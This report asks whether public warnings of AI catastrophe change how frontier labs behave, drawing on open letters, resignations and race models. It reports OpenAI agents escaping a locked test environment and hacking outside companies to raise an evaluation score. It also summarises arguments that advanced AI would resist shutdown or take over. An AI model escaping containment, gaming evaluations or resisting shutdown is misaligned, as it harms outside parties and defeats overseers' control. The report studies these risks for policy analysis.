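# Do public forecasts of AI catastrophe change the behavior of the companies they warn about?

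## The warnings, the companies, and how one could affect the other

Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, computer scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. In this report, a public warning is any public statement that makes this claim, whether in a book, an open letter, a forecast, a scenario, a resignation note or a company's disclosure about its own models. Most of these warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people in nearly every field.

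Most people who warn of AI catastrophe want the companies building AI to behave differently. Those companies have grown, published safety policies, competed fiercely and, in 2026, begun to talk about slowing down. It is hard to establish how much of this the warnings caused, and the warnings may also have had effects that nobody who gave them wanted.

### The companies and what they might change

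A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. OpenAI started in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and Altman now runs it. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several other former OpenAI employees. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off an "arms race" that drew in Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains frontier models.

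The most obvious thing a lab could change is its pace. It can delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a large body of data. It can also finish a model and hold it back, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. Outsiders see release dates but seldom see training schedules.

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a lab gives to keeping its models under control. It can differ widely from what the lab promised. OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Counting the pledge as spending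 would therefore have overstated what the company did.

Labs can also make written commitments by publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Labs began to adopt these policies in 2023, some under the name "responsible scaling policies". Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because rivals might get ahead, work against all of these. For example, a lab might cut its testing from two months to two weeks because a competitor is about to launch. From outside, this can look just like a gain in efficiency.

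Lastly, a warning could affect who builds AI, by influencing whom the labs recruit and who founds or funds new labs. It could change the industry by adding companies to it, even if no existing company changed.

### Kinds of warning

Some warnings are arguments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any final goal would find it useful to preserve itself and gather resources, so it would resist being switched off. People therefore need a way to control the first such machine before they build it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blamed his field's standard method of giving machines fixed goals, which leave out much of what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The simplest of these warnings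 is a single sentence, without reasoning, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

Other warnings include a probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first estimated about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, then raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

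A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, with or without a claim about danger. In the best-known timeline, *Situational Awareness*, former Superalignment team member Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year, not counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents that act on their own. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

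*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, presents a timeline as a story. It describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and, if its makers have failed to align it with human aims, could move against people as early as 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, cautioned that Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff had slipped to 2028 during the project, that other members of the team expected it later still, and that readers should treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A planner at a lab who remembered only the title would have taken away a date that most of the team thought too early.

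Calls for a halt ask for something specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the same nonprofit organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, as described in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's first letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015), was far milder. It asked for research and mentioned only "potential pitfalls", so it barely counts as a warning. It belongs on the list because all three DeepMind co-founders signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk.

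Insiders who resign to speak give something up, so outsiders may take them more seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, though he added that Google had acted very responsibly (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). Leike was harsher about OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Weeks afterwards, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk.

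Finally, a company may disclose alarming behavior in its own models. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios covered the episode in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the growth of the most capable models' abilities. Its title has become the usual phrase for such a slowdown. The document had 1,171 signatures at one count and more than 1,200 when Nolan (2026) wrote about it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

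| Date | Warning | Kind | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Argument | Nick Bostrom |
| January 11, 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | Call for safety research | Future of Life Institute and signers |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Argument | Stuart Russell |
| June 2022 | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Probability | Joe Carlsmith |
| March 22, 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Call for a halt | Future of Life Institute and signers |
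| May 1, 2023 | Departure from Google | Resignation | Geoffrey Hinton |
| May 30, 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Argument (bare assertion) | Center for AI Safety and signers |
| May 17, 2024 | Departure from OpenAI | Resignation | Jan Leike |
| June 4, 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Timeline | Aschenbrenner |
| June 4, 2024 | *A Right to Warn* | Insiders' letter | 13 current and former lab employees |
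| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Scenario | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| September 16, 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Argument | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| October 22, 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Call for a halt | Future of Life Institute and signers |
| July 21, 2026 | Report of agents escaping a test | Company disclosure | OpenAI |
| July 28, 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Insiders' call for the means to slow down | More than 1,000 lab employees |

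Some of the people who issue the warnings also lead the companies being warned about. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of three leading labs, all signed the 2023 extinction statement. Meta's leaders did not, but the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the 2026 employees' statement, as did Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Amodei went further in September 2026 and said the industry needed to slow down. So a warning sometimes makes public what a company's own leaders already believe, and it is often wrong to treat it as a shock from outside the company.

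### What a warning could do

A warning could lead a company to hold back or to shift toward safety work. It could also draw new entrants into the field, send a signal to rivals, create pressure through the public and the state, or have no effect.

The pause letter's organizers wanted AI labs to show restraint. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff wrote that the labs would probably like to pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that this pressure would ease if all of them publicly committed to stopping. On this account, persuading any single lab achieves little because the labs have to act together.

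A lab can also keep its pace and put more into safety, or somebody else can pay for the safety work. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded that Musk, who had signed the 2015 letter, announced a $10 million gift for research grants four days after the letter's date. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, confirms the gift on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which received it. This response was quick and traceable, but the money went through a nonprofit, so it doesn't show how any lab spent its own budget.

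The entry effect occurs when a warning draws new founders, funders or staff into building the technology it warns about. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI could be immensely powerful, perhaps soon. Some readers conclude that nobody should build it, while others see a chance to make a fortune or decide that careful people should build it first. Aschenbrenner had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI when Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized his essay for a wider audience. Kokotajlo's case is more ambiguous. He published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. He joined its policy team, so the forecast may have brought the company a worried employee without making its models more capable.

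The pause letter's organizers immediately faced a version of this objection, the complaint that they were fueling AI hype. They replied that AGI might well be possible, and sooner than many expected. That reply defends the truth of the warning but doesn't address the worry that warnings encourage new entrants, because a true warning can attract investors as easily as a false one.

When a lab's researchers warn that they are close to automating AI research, competitors learn something about what those researchers see in the lab's unreleased models, and may speed up. But the same kind of statement can also help labs slow down. Axios described the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the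 Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. It does not remove the incentive to press on, but it is a sensible starting point for negotiations.

A warning can also reach a lab through voters and officials. A week after the employees' statement appeared, US congressman Josh Gottheimer cited it together with the recent hacking incidents and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Labs may comply with such rules, resist them or help write them. Helping to write them raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to favor established firms. A lab that warns of catastrophe and asks for licensing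 might be sincere, but licensing could still leave it with fewer competitors.

A warning may also have no effect. The people who run a lab may disbelieve it, or believe it but see no way to act on their own. Or they may have already planned to do what the warner asked, in which case the warning would look successful to outsiders.

A warning can have several of these effects at once, and some can counteract others. Musk gave his $10 million to safety research in January 2015 and backed the new OpenAI within the same year. *Situational Awareness* contains a chapter on the unsolved problem of controlling superintelligence and another arguing that the free world must win the race to build it. One reader might move into safety research because of the first chapter, and another might fund a data center because of the second. Counting only a warning's intended effects would therefore overstate its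 net benefit.

### The counterfactual problem

A warning changed a company's behavior only if the company would have acted differently without it. Suppose a lab publishes a safety framework six months after an open letter. Its managers may have been responding to the letter, but they may equally have been responding to a government drafting rules, their own staff, or alarming test results from their latest model. The order of events is the same in every case, so it doesn't show what prompted the framework.

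In a single entry for 2023, the *Timeline of AI safety* lists the pause letter, the labs' move toward responsible scaling policies, a new British government taskforce, a US executive order and an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration. Each of these could have influenced the labs, and some influenced one another.

Warnings and company decisions can also share a cause. The pause letter followed the release of GPT-4, and Hinton said that the recent pace of progress had changed his mind about how far off smarter-than-human AI was. A startling new model may prompt outsiders to write letters and its makers to write policies, so the two would appear together even if the letters had no influence on the policies. A clearer example comes from July 2026, when Altman said that the breach by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its model training. If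 he had not given that reason, an observer who knew only of the pause and the employees' statement might easily have attributed the pause to the statement.

Altman's explanation is only a company head's statement. Researchers need different evidence to establish what a lab says, what it does and what it would have done without a warning. Interviews and press releases are evidence of what it says, while release dates, budgets and staff lists are evidence of what it does. To judge what it would have done otherwise, researchers have to compare labs that took a warning seriously with labs that did not, or find plans that predate the warning. A dated draft of a company's safety framework, written before the letter that supposedly prompted it, would be strong evidence that the company had already planned the framework, but labs rarely publish their drafts.

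## What theory says a public warning does in a race

Labs rarely reveal what they would have done without a warning, so some researchers use mathematical models. They can remove the warning from a model, keep everything else the same and compute the difference. The weakness is that they also decide how everyone in the model reacts. The models give different results on whether warnings make a race safer, largely because they use different assumptions about what competitors learn and when they can respond.

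### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The sociologist Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank that was sound until a rumor spread that it was insolvent. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, the queues frightened more customers, and the withdrawals ruined the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start but leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He pointed out that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not influence its orbit. The philosopher Karl Popper later wrote of the "Oedipus effect", which the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among the later names for Merton's idea.

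In another of Merton's examples, which is closer to AI, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each stockpiles arms as a precaution and sees the other's stockpile as a threat, so the expectation of war helps to cause one. A forecast that rival labs are bound to race could likewise speed up labs that would otherwise have gone more slowly. Merton added that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right from the beginning. In the same way, a race that a warning helped to start would seem to confirm the warning.

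In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because people change their behavior in response to it. Most people who warn of AI catastrophe hope their warnings will work this way. But if a warning did prevent a catastrophe, many critics would call it a false alarm.

A public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon reached the same result for election polls that year. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and such a value is called a fixed point. At least one exists if R is bounded and continuous, meaning that the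 outcome stays within limits and doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. If the forecast is a probability, R can be drawn as a curve across a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The curve starts on or above the diagonal R(P) = P and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

Suppose, as an invented example, that labs respond to warnings with caution, so that publishing a risk of catastrophe p makes the true risk 0.4 − 0.5p. With no warning, the risk is 40 percent. If a forecaster publishes that figure, the labs become cautious enough to cut the true risk to 20 percent, and her forecast is too high. If she publishes 20 percent instead, the labs are less worried and the true risk is 30 percent, so her forecast is too low. The only forecast that is still accurate after she publishes it solves p = 0.4 − 0.5p, which gives a p of about 0.27. Publishing it lowers the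 risk from 40 percent to about 27 percent.

Now suppose that alarming forecasts mainly convince founders and investors that the technology is powerful, so that more of them build it and the true risk is 0.1 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. Without a warning, the risk is 10 percent. If a forecaster publishes 10 percent, the risk rises to 15. If she corrects her figure to 15, the risk rises to 17.5. If she keeps correcting it, her forecast and the true risk will both approach 20 percent, where p = 0.1 + 0.5p, which is twice the risk without a warning.

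Both forecasters are accurate, so a good forecasting record is no evidence that a warning helped. The accurate forecast also isn't the safest one. In the cautious world, publishing 80 percent would eliminate the risk, which gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate until the labs stop believing her. In the other world, she would do best to publish nothing. Whether a warning helps, and by how much, depends on the sign and size of the coefficient of p, which the theorem doesn't specify. Real audiences may also react in both ways at once. If caution contributes −0.5p to the risk and entry contributes +0.5p, the published figure changes many people's behavior but not the total risk.

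A correct forecast may not exist if people react at a threshold. For example, a government might halt all training once the published risk reaches 30 percent, which cuts the true risk to 5 percent, and do nothing below that line, which leaves the true risk at 40 percent. Any forecast of 30 percent or more would then be much too high, and any lower forecast would be too low. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem even in well-behaved model economies, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, was more optimistic and argued that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. But to find it, as Palacio-Vera stresses, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction R, including how far people will believe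 her, and nobody has measured that for AI.

Palacio-Vera's own model divides people by how they respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy, so forecasts about them tend to be self-defeating. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, so forecasts about them tend to be self-fulfilling. A lab that races because it expects its rivals to race is a tracker. Many public warnings forecast both a catastrophe and how labs will behave, and the forecast about labs could be self-fulfilling even where the forecast of catastrophe would have been self-defeating.

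### Why knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

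Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams have chosen safety s and one cuts its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its expected payoff is se higher when it wins than when a rival does, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it expects to lose ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because when µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

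Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, so the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas give a risk of one in three. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to keep up, and sometimes both teams are weak. If each also knows the other's capability, the risk rises to about 42 percent. The stronger team always wins then, but when its lead is small it must give up some precautions to keep the other from overtaking it.

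As an exception, full openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with full openness and 78 percent with private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still safest at 50 percent.

In this model, a warning does harm when it shows rivals how close they are to the lead. A lab that discloses an alarming new ability in its own model gives competitors that information, while a philosopher who publishes an argument does not. A warning that drew in new teams would usually do harm too. In the example with e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60 percent. A warning cannot help in this model by convincing people of the danger, because every team already knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk.

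Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite view of secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or public institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise.

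The firms' behavior depends on how high the risk is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as one number, the constant risk of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risk does. If that number is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because either would do better by racing. Above (1 − g)α, a joint slowdown is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the risk is 0.9. If its rival will never slow down, a firm that is slightly ahead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader's slowing down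 would lead to lasting safety.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its new models for a fixed time before releasing them. In the middle range, joint pacing survives only if the delay is short, because a firm that can work unseen can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so news that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each holds back partly because it expects the other to speed up if it does. Labs make both kinds of decision. Setting the pace of research over several years is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, and deciding whether to shorten the tests on one AI system before a rival's launch is more like Armstrong's. Publicity about progress could therefore help labs agree on a slower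 pace but also make them more reckless in the last weeks before a release.

The cutoffs also suggest why warnings might go unheeded for years and then suddenly seem to work. If a warning raised a firm's estimate of the risk but left it below the lower cutoff, the firm would have no reason to change course. A further increase of the same size could push the estimate past that cutoff. This extrapolates from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms know the risk from the start and have nothing to learn from a warning.

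Persuasion can change the outcome of the two-state game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Each state either pauses work on superintelligence or races, which in the main setting means accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the perceived harm is low, both race. As it rises, they reach a situation in which each would pause if it could trust the other to pause, and if it is high enough, both pause regardless. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a range of perceived harm in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

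The same model suggests that publishing confident timelines could make a pause less likely. Roussel and colleagues find that being certain superintelligence is achievable encourages racing, whereas moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense, because neither side can be sure there is a prize to win. A scenario such as *AI 2027* may persuade a government both that losing control would be terrible, which in this model favors a pause, and that superintelligence is only a few years off, which favors racing.

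Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and they cite the open letters of 2023 and opinion polls. This is weak support, because letters and polls record the views of researchers and voters, while the model depends on what governments believe. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

### Joint statements and common knowledge

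A lab head could fully believe a warning and still go faster than is good for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives two reasons why separate labs go faster than a coordinated industry would. Each of N labs bears only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds, and each can improve its chance of winning at the others' expense by getting a head start.

How much a joint statement can do about this depends on which game the labs are playing. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described if certain conditions on the payoffs hold, and that this explains why development has accelerated despite researchers' warnings. But Dasdan also notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed arms races as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it expects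 the others to do the same. A stag hunt, also called an assurance game, has two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which no one does.

Suppose that two labs each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A lab that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 3q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back whenever q is above one half. Anything that raises q past that point changes what the lab does. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, the lab can expect 1 + 3q from racing, which is more than 3q for any value of q. The labs are then back in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassuring a lab that its rival will hold back doesn't give it a reason to do the same.

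In the assurance game, private agreement is not enough. Both lab heads may think a slowdown is best, but if the first does not know that the second agrees, she races. Even if somebody tells her in confidence, she may still worry that the second doubts her and will race out of fear. A public joint statement can remove all of these doubts at once, because each signer sees the others sign and knows that they see it too. Organizers have had this in mind. One stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that hosts the 2023 sentence on extinction, is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

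Yet a lab in the assurance game is helped only by common knowledge that others will hold back, which common knowledge of a danger does not provide. The 2023 statement gave its signers no information about anyone's plans. *Pacing the Frontier* came closer. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and counts its signers as about 4 percent of the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with senior people well represented. But the letter commits nobody to slowing down, and it says each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". A lab head who reads it learns that many people at rival labs would welcome a coordinated slowdown, but also that none of those labs expects to slow down alone. In an assurance game, a shared expectation of racing is enough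 to keep everyone racing, as it was for Merton's two nations.

A lab's signature is also weak evidence that it will hold back. In the example above, a lab that intends to race still gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to sign a statement in favor of restraint. Labs would need some way to check on one another before they could rely on each other's signatures, which is one argument for building the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* requested.

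A leading lab or country may not have to wait for all this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a race between two countries. In one version, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both go at full speed and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months while their safety research continues. If only the leader pauses for those 12 months, the probability is 29 percent. The leader cannot pause alone for longer without being overtaken, whereas a mutual pause of 36 months lowers the probability to 2.3 percent. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that common knowledge is most valuable for long pauses, and that a leader with a one-year lead has less of an excuse for not pausing than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

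### When a rival learns from a warning who is ahead

A lab that warns about its own models may also reveal how much progress it has made. Ding (2026) studies this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, motivated by Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Lab A has just run a safety test. It knows three things that its competitor, Lab B, does not: whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability, whether A's research has reached an advanced stage, and how much effort it would take to report the evidence, including getting outside checks and removing details that attackers could use. A can publish any evidence it has or stay silent, but it cannot fake evidence. Published evidence lets defenders act, for instance by patching software. B sees whether A has warned and then either keeps to its planned schedule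 or speeds up.

When A issues a warning, B concludes that the hazard is real, which makes rushing riskier for B too. But B also concludes that A is probably further along than B had assumed, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so B has more to gain by catching up. In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of tests produce evidence of danger. Of the labs that find such evidence, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the labs that don't. With Ding's payoffs, B wants to speed up if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that A is advanced.

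If A had to publish every dangerous finding, B would put that chance at 70 percent and speed up every time. But A can stay silent, and advanced labs have more reason to, because they have a valuable lead to lose. Suppose B's acceleration lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 3 and a less advanced lab's by 1. Let b be what A gains from reporting, including its benefit from a lower accident risk and any outside reward. The burden of reporting can be anywhere from 0 to 12.

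Take b = 4 and suppose that B always speeds up after a warning. An advanced lab then reports only if its reporting cost is below 1, and a less advanced lab only if its cost is below 3. B can infer that a warning has only a 44 percent chance of coming from an advanced lab, so it has no reason to speed up. If B instead never speeds up, both kinds of lab report equally often, the chance returns to 70 percent, and B does want to speed up. In the only stable outcome, B speeds up after 60.6 percent of warnings, advanced labs report 18 percent of their dangerous findings, and less advanced labs report 28 percent. The chance that a warning came from an advanced lab is then exactly 60 percent, the threshold at which B is indifferent between speeding up and not. A lab whose reporting cost is 3 would warn if it were less advanced but stay silent if it were advanced, even with the same evidence.

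Real companies do not set their training schedules at random. In an appendix, Ding replaces B's random choice with a cost of speeding up that only B knows, so some rivals react and others do not. A higher reward still brings both more warnings and more acceleration.

Ding assumes that, when there is a hazard, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and B speeding up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance as long as B speeds up after fewer than 75 percent of them. At b = 4, the risk falls by an average of 0.0244 percentage points across all projects, most of which have nothing to report. At b = 7, B speeds up after every warning, and the average risk rises by 0.0767 points.

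| Return from reporting (b) | Part of b that is outside reward | Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 60.6% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 100% | +0.0767 |
| 4, with a confidential channel as well | 3.25 | 8.3% | −0.1593 |

All of these changes are tiny compared with the example's starting risk of 3.6 percent. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size. A modest reward for reporting improves safety because labs publish warnings they would otherwise have withheld, but a large reward reduces safety by provoking the rival. An inspector might easily miss this damage, because between b = 0.75 and b = 4 every published warning is true and the share from advanced labs stays at 60 percent,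 even as B's rate of acceleration rises more than fivefold.

The confidential channel in the last row lets A report to defenders without B finding out. It reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and A's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced lab will therefore warn publicly only if the expected competitive loss from doing so is at most 0.25 greater. Being pursued by B lowers the lab's return by 3, so B can speed up after at most one public warning in twelve. If B did so more often, every advanced lab would use the confidential channel, and B would have no lab worth chasing. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel. Both kinds of lab also report more of what they find, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large as before.

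In Ding's most reassuring result, a lab's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though they sometimes prompt a rival to speed up. This holds when the lab's only return from reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the lab itself. Reporting takes resources and weakens the lab's competitive position, so the lab would warn only if the defenders' response lowered its own risk of an accident by more than the rival's haste raised it. Because the same accident would hit everyone, a warning that lowers the lab's risk also lowers everyone else's.

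Each part of that argument rests on an assumption that could fail. The lab must judge correctly how defenders and rivals will react. It must also gain nothing else from warning, and Ding lists publicity, legal protection for companies that report, and direct subsidies as rewards that would break the guarantee. Frontier labs get a lot of publicity from warnings, so few of their real disclosures are likely to qualify. The accident must also be shared, because if a warning protects the lab's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people, the lab may gain from a warning that makes the world less safe. The guarantee covers only warnings that labs choose to give, so it doesn't show that they give enough. In the example they give too few, which is why a small reward helps.

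B's reaction also depends on whether it can still catch A, and Ding assumes that it can. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage B, and a warning could slow the race by persuading B to give up. So the same disclosure might provoke a rival that is two months behind but deter one that is two years behind.

There is some evidence that labs react to news of one another's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumors carried no warning, so the example supports only the part of the model in which a competitor chases progress. For the Mythos disclosure, Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether it altered OpenAI's release schedule. Researchers would have to compare what OpenAI did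 with its existing computing and release plans, and separate a faster push for new abilities from a purely defensive step such as giving security teams wider access to a model.

### Speculative forecasts and new founders

Most well-known public warnings differ from the ones in Ding's model. *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contain arguments about machines that did not yet exist. No one could verify the hazard as an engineer can verify a software flaw, and defenders had nothing to patch. These warnings therefore lack the quick gain in safety that makes a warning worthwhile in the model. But they also leak no secret research progress, because a philosopher has none to reveal. A forecast by a former lab employee, such as *Situational Awareness*, is an intermediate case, because readers may suspect that the author has seen evidence of rapid progress but cannot check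 the danger he describes.

Ding draws reassurance from a lab's willingness to issue warnings that hurt its own interests. That reassurance does not extend to authors and campaigners, who lose no market lead if a rival speeds up and may gain readers, donations or investors. They may be sincere, but their decision to publish is not evidence that publishing was safe.

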